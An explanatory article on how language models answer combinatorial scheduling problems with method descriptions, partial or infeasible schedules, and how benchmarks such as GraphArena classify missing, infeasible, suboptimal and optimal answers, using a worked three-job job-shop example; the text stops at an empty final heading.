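# Why language models describe how to solve scheduling problems instead of solving them, and how that failure is measured

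## What counts as an answer to a scheduling problem

The answer to a combinatorial problem is one arrangement chosen from a finite but very large set, such as a factory schedule, a delivery route or a selection of items to load into a container. Conventional programs called solvers, such as Google's OR-Tools or the commercial product Gurobi, search for these arrangements. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, accept the same problems in plain English, but their replies do not always contain an arrangement. In *LLMs can Schedule*, Abgaryan, Harutyunyan and Cazenave (2024) asked a small model for schedules and mostly got general advice on how to make them. Other replies contain a fragment of a plan, or a complete plan that breaks the rules.

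These failures may have different causes: a habit of answering in a certain way, a limit on length, a mistake in carrying out a known method, or a lack of ability. Telling these causes apart requires an exact definition of an answer, which is easy to give for job-shop scheduling, the problem in that 2024 paper.

### The job-shop problem

A job shop runs several jobs on several machines. Each job consists of steps called operations, and each operation needs one particular machine for a given time. Google's *The Job Shop Problem*, a tutorial for OR-Tools, lists three rules: a job's operations must run in their given order, a machine can work on only one operation at a time, and an operation, once started, must run to its end. A solution gives a start time for every operation.

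Operation j of job i takes time p(i,j), and a schedule assigns it a start time S(i,j), so it ends at S(i,j) + p(i,j). The order rule requires S(i,j+1) ≥ S(i,j) + p(i,j). The machine rule requires that, of any two operations on the same machine, one ends by the time the other starts. The makespan is the time at which the last operation ends, and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

A schedule is feasible if it is complete and breaks none of these rules. A feasible schedule is optimal if no other feasible schedule has a smaller makespan.

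Abgaryan and colleagues print a small instance with three jobs and three machines. Times are in minutes.

| | First operation | Second operation | Third operation | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 0 | M0, 105 | M1, 29 | M2, 213 | 347 |
| Job 1 | M2, 193 | M1, 18 | M0, 213 | 424 |
| Job 2 | M0, 78 | M2, 74 | M1, 221 | 373 |

Although start times could be any numbers, a search for the shortest makespan only has to consider the order in which the jobs use each machine. Once those orders are set, every operation can start as soon as its job and its machine are both free, and waiting longer never shortens the makespan. Three jobs can use a machine in 6 orders, so three machines give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Some of these are impossible. If Job 1 goes before Job 0 on M1, and Job 0 goes before Job 1 on M2, each job waits for the other forever. Six jobs and six machines give about 1.4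 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and with twenty of each the count has 368 digits.

For the three-job instance, OR-Tools produced this schedule:

| Machine | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Job 2, 0–78 | Job 0, 78–183 | Job 1, 230–443 |
| M1 | Job 0, 183–212 | Job 1, 212–230 | Job 2, 267–488 |
| M2 | Job 1, 0–193 | Job 2, 193–267 | Job 0, 267–480 |

The last operation to finish is Job 2's on M1, so the makespan is 488 minutes. No schedule can finish sooner. The longest job takes 424 minutes and the busiest machine, M2, has 193 + 74 + 213 = 480 minutes of work, which proves only that the makespan must be at least 480. Considering which job uses M2 first rules out any makespan below 488.

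- Suppose it is not Job 1. Then M2 must wait for Job 2, which needs 78 minutes on M0 beforehand, or for Job 0, which needs 134 minutes on M0 and M1. Either way M2's 480 minutes of work start at 78 or later and end at 558 or later.
- Suppose it is Job 1. Then Job 2 cannot get onto M2 before 193. It needs 74 minutes there and 221 more on M1, so it cannot finish before 193 + 74 + 221 = 488.

### Five responses to the same instance

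The five responses below are invented. Each replies to a request to schedule the three jobs with the smallest possible makespan.

The descriptive response explains a method and contains no solution:

> To minimise the makespan, keep a list of the operations that are ready to start. Whenever a machine becomes free, use a priority dispatching rule, such as Shortest Processing Time or Most Work Remaining, to choose the next operation. Continue until every operation is scheduled, then read off the latest completion time. For larger instances, a constraint solver usually gives better results.

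This description is true, but it would apply unchanged to any other job shop. Dispatching rules of this kind are standard practice, and *Starjob* (Abgaryan, Cazenave and Harutyunyan, 2025) compares its trained model against four of them.

Turning the description into a schedule takes very little work. Under Shortest Processing Time, the shortest waiting operation goes first. At time 0, Job 0 and Job 2 are both ready for M0, and Job 2 starts because it needs 78 minutes there and Job 0 needs 105. Job 1 starts on M2, where no other job is waiting. At 78, Job 0 starts on M0, and at 183 it moves to M1. At 193, M2 becomes free and Job 2 starts there, the only job waiting for it while Job 0 is still on M1. At 212, Job 0 leaves M1 and Job 1 runs there for 18 minutes, then moves to M0 at 230. At 267, Job 2 moves from M2 to M1, and Job 0 starts on M2. This is the schedule OR-Tools found, with makespan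 488. Dispatching rules are not guaranteed to reach the optimum, but here the description is correct and the method works; the answer lacks only a page of additions and comparisons.

A partial answer makes some of the required decisions and omits others. For example, a response might schedule Job 2 on M0 from 0 to 78, Job 1 on M2 from 0 to 193 and Job 0 on M0 from 78 to 183, and then say that the remaining operations follow in the same way. These three operations, out of nine, match the optimal schedule, but the response does not specify which job follows Job 1 on M2. The schedule can end at 488 if Job 2 is next, but no earlier than 720 if Job 0 is.

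A complete but infeasible answer is harder to spot. Suppose a response copies the optimal schedule but starts Job 0 on M2 at 212 instead of 267. Job 0 leaves M1 at 212, so its own steps are still in order, and its last operation now ends at 425. But Job 2 occupies M2 from 193 to 267, so the two jobs overlap on that machine for 55 minutes. The response gives a start time for all nine operations, keeps every job's steps in order and has no arithmetic errors. Its stated makespan of 488 is the true maximum of its end times and equals the optimum. Only comparing the time intervals on M2 reveals the fault, so a grading program has to check the schedule itself as well as the makespan.

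Now a feasible but poor answer, in which Job 0 goes before Job 2 on both M0 and M2:

| Machine | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Job 0, 0–105 | Job 2, 105–183 | Job 1, 211–424 |
| M1 | Job 0, 105–134 | Job 1, 193–211 | Job 2, 480–701 |
| M2 | Job 1, 0–193 | Job 0, 193–406 | Job 2, 406–480 |

The schedule breaks no rules, and its makespan is 701 minutes. Such a shortfall is usually measured by the optimality gap, which is the difference from the best known value as a percentage of that value. Here it is (701 − 488) / 488, or about 44%. A first-come, first-served rule that breaks ties in favor of the lower job number produces this schedule, so a careful worker with a plausible method could well produce it too. The whole loss comes from M2, where Job 2, which has the most work remaining, waits behind Job 0's 213-minute operation. Those 213 minutes account for the entire difference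 between 701 and 488.

The last of the five is an optimal answer. The OR-Tools schedule is one, but not the only one. If Job 0 goes before Job 2 on M0 but Job 2 still goes before Job 0 on M2, the makespan is again 488. An evaluator who compared a model's text with the solver's line by line would wrongly reject that schedule. The response doesn't need to prove optimality, since the request was for a schedule.

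*Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions that cover all of these cases and many problems besides scheduling. An instance has a set of possible solutions, an objective function f to minimise or maximise, and a list of constraints, each of which returns 1 if a solution satisfies it and 0 otherwise. A solution is feasible when every constraint returns 1, and the feasibility rate is the share of all test instances for which the model's answer is feasible. Another function maps the model's text to a solution, usually by searching the text for a fixed pattern. The descriptive response fails at this step because it contains no schedule to test against the constraints. The infeasible answer can be mapped to a solution, but that solution violates a constraint. The 701-minute answer is feasible but does badly on f, which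 can be measured with an optimality gap because the answer is feasible.

### Hard to optimise, hard to satisfy

It is tempting to excuse a model that fails at scheduling on the ground that scheduling is known to be hard. The mathematics behind this is solid. Garey, Johnson and Sethi (1976), in *Complexity of Flowshop and Jobshop Scheduling*, proved that finding the shortest job-shop schedule is NP-complete for every number of machines from two upwards. (Strictly, "NP-complete" applies to the yes-or-no question whether a schedule of a given length exists. For the task of finding the shortest one, the usual term is "NP-hard".)

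A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems whose answers are easy to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the instance. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way much faster than trying all groups of 300. Colouring a map with three colours and finding the shortest tour through a list of cities belong to the same family, along with tens of thousands of other problems, and either all of them have fast methods or none does. The P versus NP question, still open in December 2026, asks whether these fast methods exist.

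This result describes how the effort grows across all instances as they get larger, so it doesn't excuse failing on an instance with 216 combinations, which a person can solve by hand. It also applies only to finding the best schedule. In the job shop, you can always get a feasible schedule with almost no effort by running the jobs one after another. In the three-job instance, Job 0 runs from 0 to 347, Job 1 from 347 to 771 and Job 2 from 771 to 1144. Only one operation runs at a time, so no machine has two jobs at once. Google uses the same observation to set an upper limit on the makespan before the solver starts. A makespan of 1144 is very poor, with a gap of 134%, but the schedule is feasible. The same method works for twenty jobs on twenty machines, where the schedule has 400 operations and each one takes a single addition.

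A solver can also find a feasible schedule without proving that it is optimal. Abgaryan and colleagues used OR-Tools, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance, to produce feasible solutions for about 120,000 random instances of up to twenty jobs and twenty machines. Above ten jobs and ten machines, they could no longer guarantee that the solutions were optimal.

Valid answers to other well-known problems are just as easy to find, although the best answers are hard to find. If a road connects every pair of cities, a traveller can visit them in any order and make a valid tour. The vertex cover problem requires choosing points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point, and choosing all the points is valid.

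Timetabling is different because the number of periods is usually fixed. Three exams that pairwise share students cannot fit into two periods, even if we accept a worse timetable elsewhere. *On the Connectedness of Clash-free Timetables* (Mühlenthaler and Wanka, 2015) defines the university version: every event needs a room and a period, no two events may have the same room in the same period, and no two conflicting events may have the same period. Finding any timetable that meets these conditions is NP-hard because the task contains graph colouring: draw a point for each event, link the events that conflict, and colour the points so that no two linked points share a colour, with one colour for each period. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) also notes that the constraints in educational timetabling often make it hard to find even a feasible timetable.

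A small change to a scheduling problem can make it much harder. *A Survey of Automated Timetabling* (Schaerf, 1995) describes a school with a fixed number of periods, in which each teacher must give each class a certain number of lessons and nobody can be in two lessons at once. Even, Itai and Shamir proved that a timetable for this school always exists unless some teacher or class has more lessons than there are periods, and that a fast method can find it. They also proved that if teachers and classes can be unavailable in some periods, even deciding whether a timetable exists is NP-complete. The problem becomes easy again if classes are always available and each teacher is available for exactly two periods.

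A deadline can also make it hard to find a feasible schedule for a job shop. If all the jobs in the three-job instance must finish by minute 488, the serial schedule and the 701-minute schedule are both infeasible, and finding a feasible schedule becomes as hard as finding an optimal one. With a deadline of 487, no feasible schedule exists. An infeasible answer therefore means different things in different tests. For a timetable with few free periods, the model may have failed at a search that nobody knows how to do fast. For a job shop without a deadline, NP-hardness doesn't explain the failure, because the model has made a bookkeeping error.

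### How a language model writes an answer

A solver works on the schedule directly. It can place an operation, find that the placement doesn't work, undo it and try another. A language model produces text, and the schedule exists only as part of that text.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the request, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks the most probable token, or one a little less probable, and adds it to the end of the text. The process repeats with the longer text until a special token marks the end of the response. No step in this loop compares the intervals on M2. If the finished schedule is feasible, it is because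 the model assigned high probability to each of the right numbers in turn.

The order of writing matters too. Jiang and colleagues point out that such a model cannot easily revise its earlier decisions. Suppose a model has already written that Job 1 uses M2 from 0 to 193 and that Job 0 follows from 193 to 406. No schedule that keeps those assignments can end before 701, however good the remaining choices are. To avoid the mistake, the model would have had to work out, before writing that line, that Job 2 still had 295 minutes of work left.

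Training a model to predict text does not by itself make it answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with GPT, in which the model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That would be a plausible next item in a list of exercises, but it doesn't help the person who asked. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of requests paired with suitable responses. They usually then train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Below, "instruction-tuned model" means a model that has had further training of this kind and can follow requests and hold a conversation. This training rewards text that resembles a good response, and it need not include any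 job-shop instances.

A reasoning model has had additional training to write out a long working before it answers. Developers give it tasks with a definite right answer, especially mathematics, and reward the responses that a program can confirm as correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, such systems break problems into smaller steps and compare alternative answers, which takes more computation for each request, and their working can become irrelevant or repetitive. In scheduling, comparing alternatives loosens the constraint that Jiang and colleagues describe, since the model can try Job 0 second on M2 in its working, get 701, and try Job 2 instead before giving its final answer. However long the working is, the response counts as a solution only if all nine start times appear at the end.

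## The first reports of models explaining instead of scheduling

Abgaryan and colleagues reported the behaviour in August 2024, in three sentences of *LLMs can Schedule*. They tested Phi-3-Mini, a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft with 3.8 billion parameters. They ran it zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt and no training on the task. The model "consistently produced general descriptions of how to solve the problem". It occasionally gave a partial solution, but most of those were infeasible.

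In March 2025, *Starjob*, by the same three researchers, reported the same behavior in a second model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They limited themselves to one graphics card and used a compressed copy of the model that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 32. *Starjob* repeats word for word the sentence Abgaryan and colleagues had used to describe Phi-3's responses, and adds that changing the prompt did not help. The model produced partial solutions only occasionally, for very small instances such as two or three jobs on two machines, and their layout changed every time, so a program could hardly read them.

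If Llama 3.1 8B could not solve instances with two or three jobs on two machines, the size of the search is not the reason. Two jobs on two machines make four operations, with only four combinations of machine orders. A schedule that runs one job after the other can be computed with four additions. Three jobs on two machines make six operations and 36 combinations.

The remark about layout is a separate complaint, about models that do produce a schedule. If a person can read the schedule but a program can't, the grader records a missing answer.

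The phrase "mostly infeasible" in the 2024 paper is ambiguous too. Strictly speaking, a partial answer can never be feasible, because it is incomplete, so the phrase must have a looser meaning. The paper describes a program that checks its trained model's answers by comparing machines and durations with the problem, looking for overlaps on each machine, and checking the order of operations within each job. A partial answer without conflicts would pass these checks. In the later conference version of *Starjob*, Abgaryan and colleagues add a check that every operation appears exactly once.

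That conference version no longer contains the zero-shot passage. It still reports training the 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, and its conclusion calls the work a test of whether language models "could generate any feasible solutions", but it doesn't say what the model did before training. It gives no reason for the cut. The passage may have been removed to save space, and its removal doesn't amount to a retraction.

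### What the remarks leave out

Both passages explain the decision to train a model, and both are followed immediately by the solver settings for the training data. Neither includes counts, transcripts, a list of the prompts tried, or a comparison with a larger model. The 2024 paper lists a comparison with larger models as future work.

The missing count matters because "consistently" could describe five trials or five hundred. If a researcher runs n independent trials and never sees a complete schedule, the result is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any true success rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.05. That allows a success rate of up to 45% after five trials, 14% after twenty, and 3% after a hundred. Without the count, a reader can't tell whether the model produces a schedule four times in ten or almost never.

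The wording of the zero-shot prompts may matter more, but the 2024 paper does not give it in full. The paper prints the text of an instance, which opens with "Optimize schedule for 3 Jobs across 3 Machines to minimize makespan" and then gives the rules and times. This text does not request a start time for each operation or set a format, so if it was the whole prompt, a model could take it for a request for advice. The training runs put one of three instructions in front of the problem. One requests "a solution schedule", which is clear enough, but another requests "the steps of a solution", and an outline of how to solve a job shop is a fair reply to that. The paper does not specify whether the zero-shot trials used any of these instructions.

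The example printed in *Starjob* is no better as a record of the trial. It reuses the three-job instance from the 2024 paper, with the same times, but lists every job's machines in the order M0, M1, M2 and calls the third job J3. The printed solution still sends Job 1 to M2 first, which violates that order. The mismatch is probably a copying error, and a wrong machine order wouldn't make a model give advice instead of a schedule, but nobody could repeat the trial exactly from the paper.

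In 2024, Abgaryan and colleagues noticed that their trained Phi-3 drifted from the format it had learned when compressed to 8-bit or 4-bit precision, so they tested it at 16 bits. For *Starjob*, they ran Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, and the layout of its partial answers kept changing. Compression may also have caused this. Running the uncompressed model on a few of the same instances would have helped to settle the question, but they report no such run.

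Without transcripts, readers also can't check whether the general descriptions were correct. The conference version does print one exchange, in which the trained model was asked what had made the three-job instance hard. The reply was that M2 was the bottleneck and that the sequence of the three jobs on M2 determined the makespan of 488. This sounds right, but M2 finishes at 480. The sequence that ends at 488 is Job 1 on M2, Job 2 on M2 and then Job 2 on M1 (193 + 74 + 221). A description of a solution method can also sound right and be wrong, so giving one instead of a solution does not necessarily show that a model has learned the method.

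### Looking for the same behaviour elsewhere

The two remarks come from the same three people and partly share wording, so they are weaker evidence than two independent reports. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider research up to the end of 2024. From more than 2,000 records, it kept 103 studies, 28 of which had models generate solutions directly. Its appendix summarises each study in a few sentences, and none of the summaries mentions a model describing a method when the researchers wanted an answer.

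This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the summaries mostly describe what the researchers built and rarely how the models failed. The review also gives little evidence about a related behaviour, returning a program when someone asks for the answer itself. Models wrote code in 36 of the studies, but usually because the researchers wanted code.

The review also suggests how descriptive responses could go unrecorded. Da Ros and colleagues found no metric shared across the field. Accuracy is the most common, but its meaning varies with the task. Many studies score the objective value of the solutions, which can't be calculated for a response that contains no solution. Seven of the experimental studies give no details of the language model. The reviewers also warn that their selection may favour studies with positive results. A team whose model gave only advice would have had little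 to publish, and Abgaryan's group probably mentioned its zero-shot trials only because the later training worked.

A prompt can also keep the behaviour from appearing at all. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tests models including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on scheduling problems in plain English. Its system prompt (a standing instruction that applies to every request) requires them to give only the final schedule and forbids external tools and solvers. This makes sense for grading, but it means the results can't show how often these models would describe a method if allowed to.

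Other researchers asked for schedules and got them. Jobson and Li (2024), in *Investigating the Potential of Using Large Language Models for Scheduling*, asked GPT-4, zero-shot, to assign papers to conference sessions, ignoring times and parallel tracks. On average, the schedules left out fewer than three papers and added two sessions that should not have been there. These errors made the schedules infeasible, but they were mostly complete, and Jobson and Li judged that a person could finish them by moving a couple of papers.

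*Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025) reports a test with a single scenario, in which the models had to distribute computing tasks over the machines of a high-performance system. Every model produced a feasible schedule and, in the same response, an explanation, which the evaluators also rated. One scenario is little evidence of how reliable the models are, but it shows that language models do not always give advice instead of a schedule.

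For the Llama remark, the closest comparison is with Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the same model. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GraphArena*, gave it and nine other models 10,000 problems about networks. Six of the ten problem types were NP-complete, among them the shortest tour through a set of cities. A program searched each response for an answer and recorded the response as missing if it found none, which is where a purely descriptive response would end up. On the NP-complete problems, the feasible and infeasible answers of Llama 3 8B add up to 99.6%, for small networks and for large ones. That leaves 0.4% missing. (Size was no guarantee: Qwen2.5-72B, with nine times as many parameters, left more than a third of the large NP-complete problems without a readable answer.)

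Only 58% of Llama 3 8B's answers were feasible on small networks and 24% on large ones, but it almost always gave an answer. Its successor reportedly failed to do so on job shops.

The solved example that Tang and colleagues put in every prompt may explain the difference. An example shows the model that it should reply with a solution and what a solution looks like, and Abgaryan's group didn't include one. But the tasks and models also differed, since a tour is a short list of places while a schedule needs a start time for every operation, and the Llama copy in *Starjob* was compressed. The comparison therefore can't prove that an example would have led the model to write schedules instead of descriptions, though it makes it hard to argue that models of this size couldn't attempt a combinatorial problem.

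### What follows from the remarks

The remarks are good evidence for the narrow claim that Phi-3-Mini and a compressed Llama 3.1 8B described methods instead of giving schedules when one group of researchers tried them. The researchers saw the responses themselves and based their next step on them. The model names and dates matter when citing this observation, because the papers appeared in 2024 and 2025, and both models are from 2024 and far weaker than those in use at the end of 2026.

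The claim that general-purpose language models respond this way is much broader. To test it, researchers would have to give the same prompts to many models, large and small, without telling them to leave out explanations, and count descriptive responses separately from cut-off or unreadable ones. The remarks include no such test, and GPT-4's conference schedules show that the behaviour was not universal in 2024.

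The remarks don't show that language models cannot schedule. Even a complete but infeasible schedule is hard to interpret. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) uses the 2024 job-shop paper to illustrate why. In direct generation, the model interprets the problem and searches for a solution in a single step, so an evaluator can't easily tell a misread constraint from a failed search. A descriptive response gives the evaluator even less evidence because it contains no schedule to check. After fine-tuning, both Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 8B produced feasible schedules, so their size alone did not make the task impossible.

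## How graders tell missing, infeasible and feasible answers apart

The early reports did not count how often the models described a method instead of producing a schedule. Counting this requires sorting thousands of replies, which evaluators mostly do with a program. The program's rules determine whether a descriptive response gets its own label, is counted as infeasible, or is left out of the statistics.

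### From a reply to a verdict

A grader first searches the reply for anything that looks like a solution. Abgaryan and colleagues do this with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Their trained model writes one line per operation, such as "Job 2 Operation 0 on Machine 0 : 0 + 78 -> 78". The patterns extract the job, operation, machine, start, duration and end, and also the makespan if the reply includes one. This works because the model learned a fixed layout in training. The patterns would miss the same information in a sentence like "Job 2 goes onto M0 right away and leaves after 78 minutes".

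In its test of 200 questions about networks, the data company Snorkel AI uses a second language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite each final answer in a standard form before the comparison. This allows for odd layouts, but if the reply contains only a description, GPT-4o might supply the solution that the tested model left out, since it can solve small problems itself.

Extraction can also fail on a correct answer. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), which examines solver programs written by language models, gives the example of a tour that starts and ends at a depot. The problem text often doesn't specify whether to list the depot once or twice, so a model can return a valid route and still fail because it used the wrong format.

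The program should next check that the schedule is complete, which for the three-job instance means that it contains each of the nine operations exactly once. An empty list would pass all three checks in the 2024 job-shop paper, so those checks alone would label even a descriptive response feasible.

The program then tests every constraint, using the durations in the problem, not those in the reply. Suppose a reply shortens Job 2's operation on M2 from 74 minutes to 19, running it from 193 to 212, and starts Job 0 there at 212. The two intervals no longer overlap, so only a comparison with the original durations exposes the error. To find overlaps, the program sorts the operations on each machine by start time and compares each one with the next. It must allow an operation to start the minute the previous one ends. In the OR-Tools schedule, Job 0 leaves M0 at 183 and starts on M1 at 183,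 and a test that requires a gap between operations would reject it.

If the schedule passes, the program computes the makespan from the start times and ignores the figure in the reply, which may be wrong. For example, a model could print the 701-minute schedule and write "makespan: 488" underneath. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) report a similar error, in which GPT-5.2-pro once gave a correct assignment with an objective value 2.3 times the true one.

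The last step compares the recomputed value with a solver's. The solver may run out of time before proving its schedule optimal, as OR-Tools could on the larger job-shop instances. "Optimal" then means only "as good as the best known schedule", and a model could in principle beat that schedule and get a negative optimality gap.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, express this procedure with much the same definitions as Jiang and colleagues. A parser ψ maps the model's text y to a solution x in the set X of well-formed solutions. The parser is a *partial* function, meaning that it is undefined for some inputs, as division is undefined when the divisor is zero. With constraints cᵢ, an objective f to minimise and the optimal value f*, every text falls into exactly one class:

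- ψ(y) is undefined: the answer is missing.
- ψ(y) = x, but some cᵢ(x) = 0: the answer is infeasible.
- ψ(y) = x, every cᵢ(x) = 1 and f(x) > f*: the answer is feasible but suboptimal.
- ψ(y) = x, every cᵢ(x) = 1 and f(x) = f*: the answer is optimal.

A response that only describes how to solve the problem counts as missing. A partial schedule also counts as missing if the grader's parser accepts only complete schedules. If the parser accepts incomplete schedules too, completeness becomes one of the constraints, and the partial schedule is infeasible.

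The five invented responses from the worked instance come out as follows.

| Response | Operations found | Faults found | Makespan from start times | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 0 of 9 | nothing to check | none | missing |
| Partial | 3 of 9 | six operations absent | none | missing or infeasible |
| Complete, with an overlap | 9 of 9 | Jobs 0 and 2 overlap on M2 | 488 | infeasible |
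| Complete but slow | 9 of 9 | none | 701 | feasible, gap 44% |
| Solver's schedule | 9 of 9 | none | 488 | optimal |

A grader that compared only final numbers would pass the third response, even if it recomputed the makespan from the start times.

### GraphArena's four classes

The clearest published scheme of this kind is GraphArena, the 2024 benchmark on which Llama 3 8B almost always gave an answer. For each of its ten tasks, Tang and colleagues sampled 500 small and 500 large graphs (networks of points and links) from real data such as co-authorships, friendships, flight routes and molecules. Four tasks have fast methods, such as finding the shortest path between two points. The other six are NP-complete and include finding the shortest tour, the smallest vertex cover and the largest clique (a group whose members all link to one another). Even the large graphs are small for a solver,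 with 10 to 20 airports for the tours and 15 to 30 points for the cliques, but a problem written out as text can take up to 6,000 tokens.

Every prompt contains one solved example and an instruction to answer with a list in square brackets. For tours, the requested list begins and ends with the same airport, which removes the ambiguity about the depot.

The grader first tries to extract the list. If it can't, the answer is *missing*. If the list breaks the task's basic requirement, the answer is *hallucinatory*, GraphArena's term for a well-formatted but infeasible answer. A feasible list is *correct* if its score equals the optimum found by exhaustive search, and *suboptimal* otherwise. A tour that leaves out half the airports counts as hallucinatory, so this scheme groups partial answers with infeasible ones.

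One of the paper's examples could mislead graders in the same way as the 488-minute schedule. The largest clique in a co-author network has four members. DeepSeek-V2 found it, and GPT-4o found a valid clique of three. Llama 3 8B named four authors, two of whom had never worked together. Graders who checked only the size of the group would have marked the Llama answer correct and the GPT-4o answer wrong.

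### How many answers were missing

Tang and colleagues did not tabulate missing answers, saying that these made up less than 1% "in most cases". Their results table lists the share of feasible answers (correct or suboptimal) and the share of hallucinatory ones. Subtracting both percentages from 100 gives the missing share. The table below does this for four models on the large NP-complete problems, in percent.

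| Model | Correct | Suboptimal | Hallucinatory | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 44.7 | 47.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 3.0 |
| Mixtral | 1.6 | 27.8 | 64.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.7 | 20.7 | 42.1 | 36.5 |

The full table has 40 such averages, one for each combination of model (ten), graph size (small or large) and task type (easy or NP-complete). Less than 1% of answers are missing in only 15 of them. An earlier version of the paper, which tested some older models in place of newer ones, has the same sentence, and 29 of its 40 averages fit that description. The sentence was probably left unchanged when the numbers were updated. It could still be true if "cases" means single tasks, because one bad task can push an average above 1%.

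The Mixtral figure may be unreliable. The earlier version lists the same feasible and hallucinatory shares, to within rounding, for Gemma-7B, so one of the versions probably has some rows in the wrong order. The earlier version has no Qwen2.5-72B row, but the appendix supports that model's low feasible share.

GraphArena's scores are now out of date. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that, over nine of the ten tasks, DeepSeek-V3 averages 72.4% correct on the small graphs and 45.1% on the large ones, compared with 53.5% and 16.6% for GPT-4o-mini. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) uses a newer collection of graph problems to compare Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched on and off. On graphs of 31 to 50 points, the model scores 0.63 with the reasoning and 0.10 without it, on the stricter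 of two measures that run from 0 to 1. Such scores give less information than GraphArena's four classes because wrong and missing answers both count as zero.

### What the missing answers were

The missing class mixes descriptive responses with empty replies, refusals, cut-off text and complete solutions in an unexpected layout. This mixing hardly matters for nine of the ten models, since at most 6% of their answers to large NP-complete problems were classed as missing. If these models often gave descriptive responses, those responses must have been counted in another class.

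A descriptive response could still contain a list that the grader extracts as an answer, though this is unlikely to happen often. The prompt includes a bracketed answer to its example problem, and a reply might explain the method and repeat that list as an illustration. The list would almost certainly fail the new problem's check, so the reply would count as hallucinatory. The missing share is therefore an upper limit on the share of descriptive responses only if the grader never extracts a list this way.

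Qwen2.5-72B is the exception. The appendix to GraphArena prints the prompts but no sorted replies, so it doesn't show what this model's missing replies contained. It does compare each model's answers with those of three simple algorithms, one of which generates a random valid cover for vertex-cover problems. On the small versions of these problems, Qwen2.5-72B lost to all three algorithms equally often, in 96.4% of cases. The identical figures suggest that in nearly all these cases the model had no valid cover to compare. Choosing every point always gives a valid cover, so the difficulty of the search can't be the reason. But the comparison doesn't separate missing answers from infeasible ones, so the cause could be a description given in place of an answer, a formatting habit or a misread task.

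Some answers may also be missing because long replies were cut off. Tang and colleagues set no limit on reply length, which makes this less likely, but the services that ran the larger models may have had their own limits. Problem size doesn't explain the pattern well either. On the tasks with fast methods, Qwen2.5-72B gave no readable answer to 13.5% of the small problems and 8.0% of the large ones.

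GPT-4o's results also suggest that hard problems are not the only source of missing answers. Listing the common neighbours of two points is easy, since it only requires comparing two lists, yet GPT-4o gave no readable answer to 12% of these problems on large real networks. On random networks of similar size, it left none unanswered. On large tours, its share of missing answers was 0.2% when the prompt gave the distances as a list of links and 18.2% when it gave them as a table, if the printed figures are right. These differences suggest that the format of the input or output contributes to missing answers, because a fixed habit of describing methods wouldn't explain either one.

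### Four remedies and where the answers went

Tang and colleagues tried four ways to improve the answers. In one, they added up to four examples, solved step by step, to the prompts for two of the easy tasks. A single example helped DeepSeek-V2 considerably on one task, while GPT-4o and Mixtral gained little and sometimes did worse with more examples. In another, on three tasks with large graphs, GPT-4o-mini either produced up to 16 answers, from which a checker picked the best, or revised its answer over up to five rounds with earlier results as hints. Infeasible answers became much rarer, but correct answers increased only on the simpler tasks.

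The other two remedies were code and fine-tuning. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model wrote and ran programs to solve the problems. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B had further training on 10,000 additional problems with correct solutions. On small graphs and easy tasks, this raised Qwen2-7B from 20.4% correct to 84.3%. The large NP-complete problems look different once the missing share is computed, again in percent:

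| Model and method | Correct | All feasible | Hallucinatory | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 6.3 | 53.4 | 43.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o, with code | 7.9 | 46.8 | 35.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2, direct answer | 3.1 | 40.9 | 58.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2, with code | 3.5 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, before training | 1.5 | 29.8 | 68.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, after training | 6.2 | 26.8 | 50.5 | 22.7 |

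Tang and colleagues conclude that writing code effectively reduced hallucinations, and the hallucinatory share falls in every pair. But the feasible share falls too, and the missing share rises by 15 to 38 points. For DeepSeek-V2, code reduced infeasible answers by about 21 points and feasible ones by 17, and missing answers rose by the same total. Programs that crash, run too long or print the wrong thing could all cause this. Without the missing column, a reader could not see that much of the drop in mistakes comes from the model giving fewer answers.

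The four untreated models in the earlier table have the same problem. On the large NP-complete problems, Qwen2.5-72B has the lowest hallucination rate of all ten models, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but also the lowest feasible share.

### Scoring choices that hide or reveal the pattern

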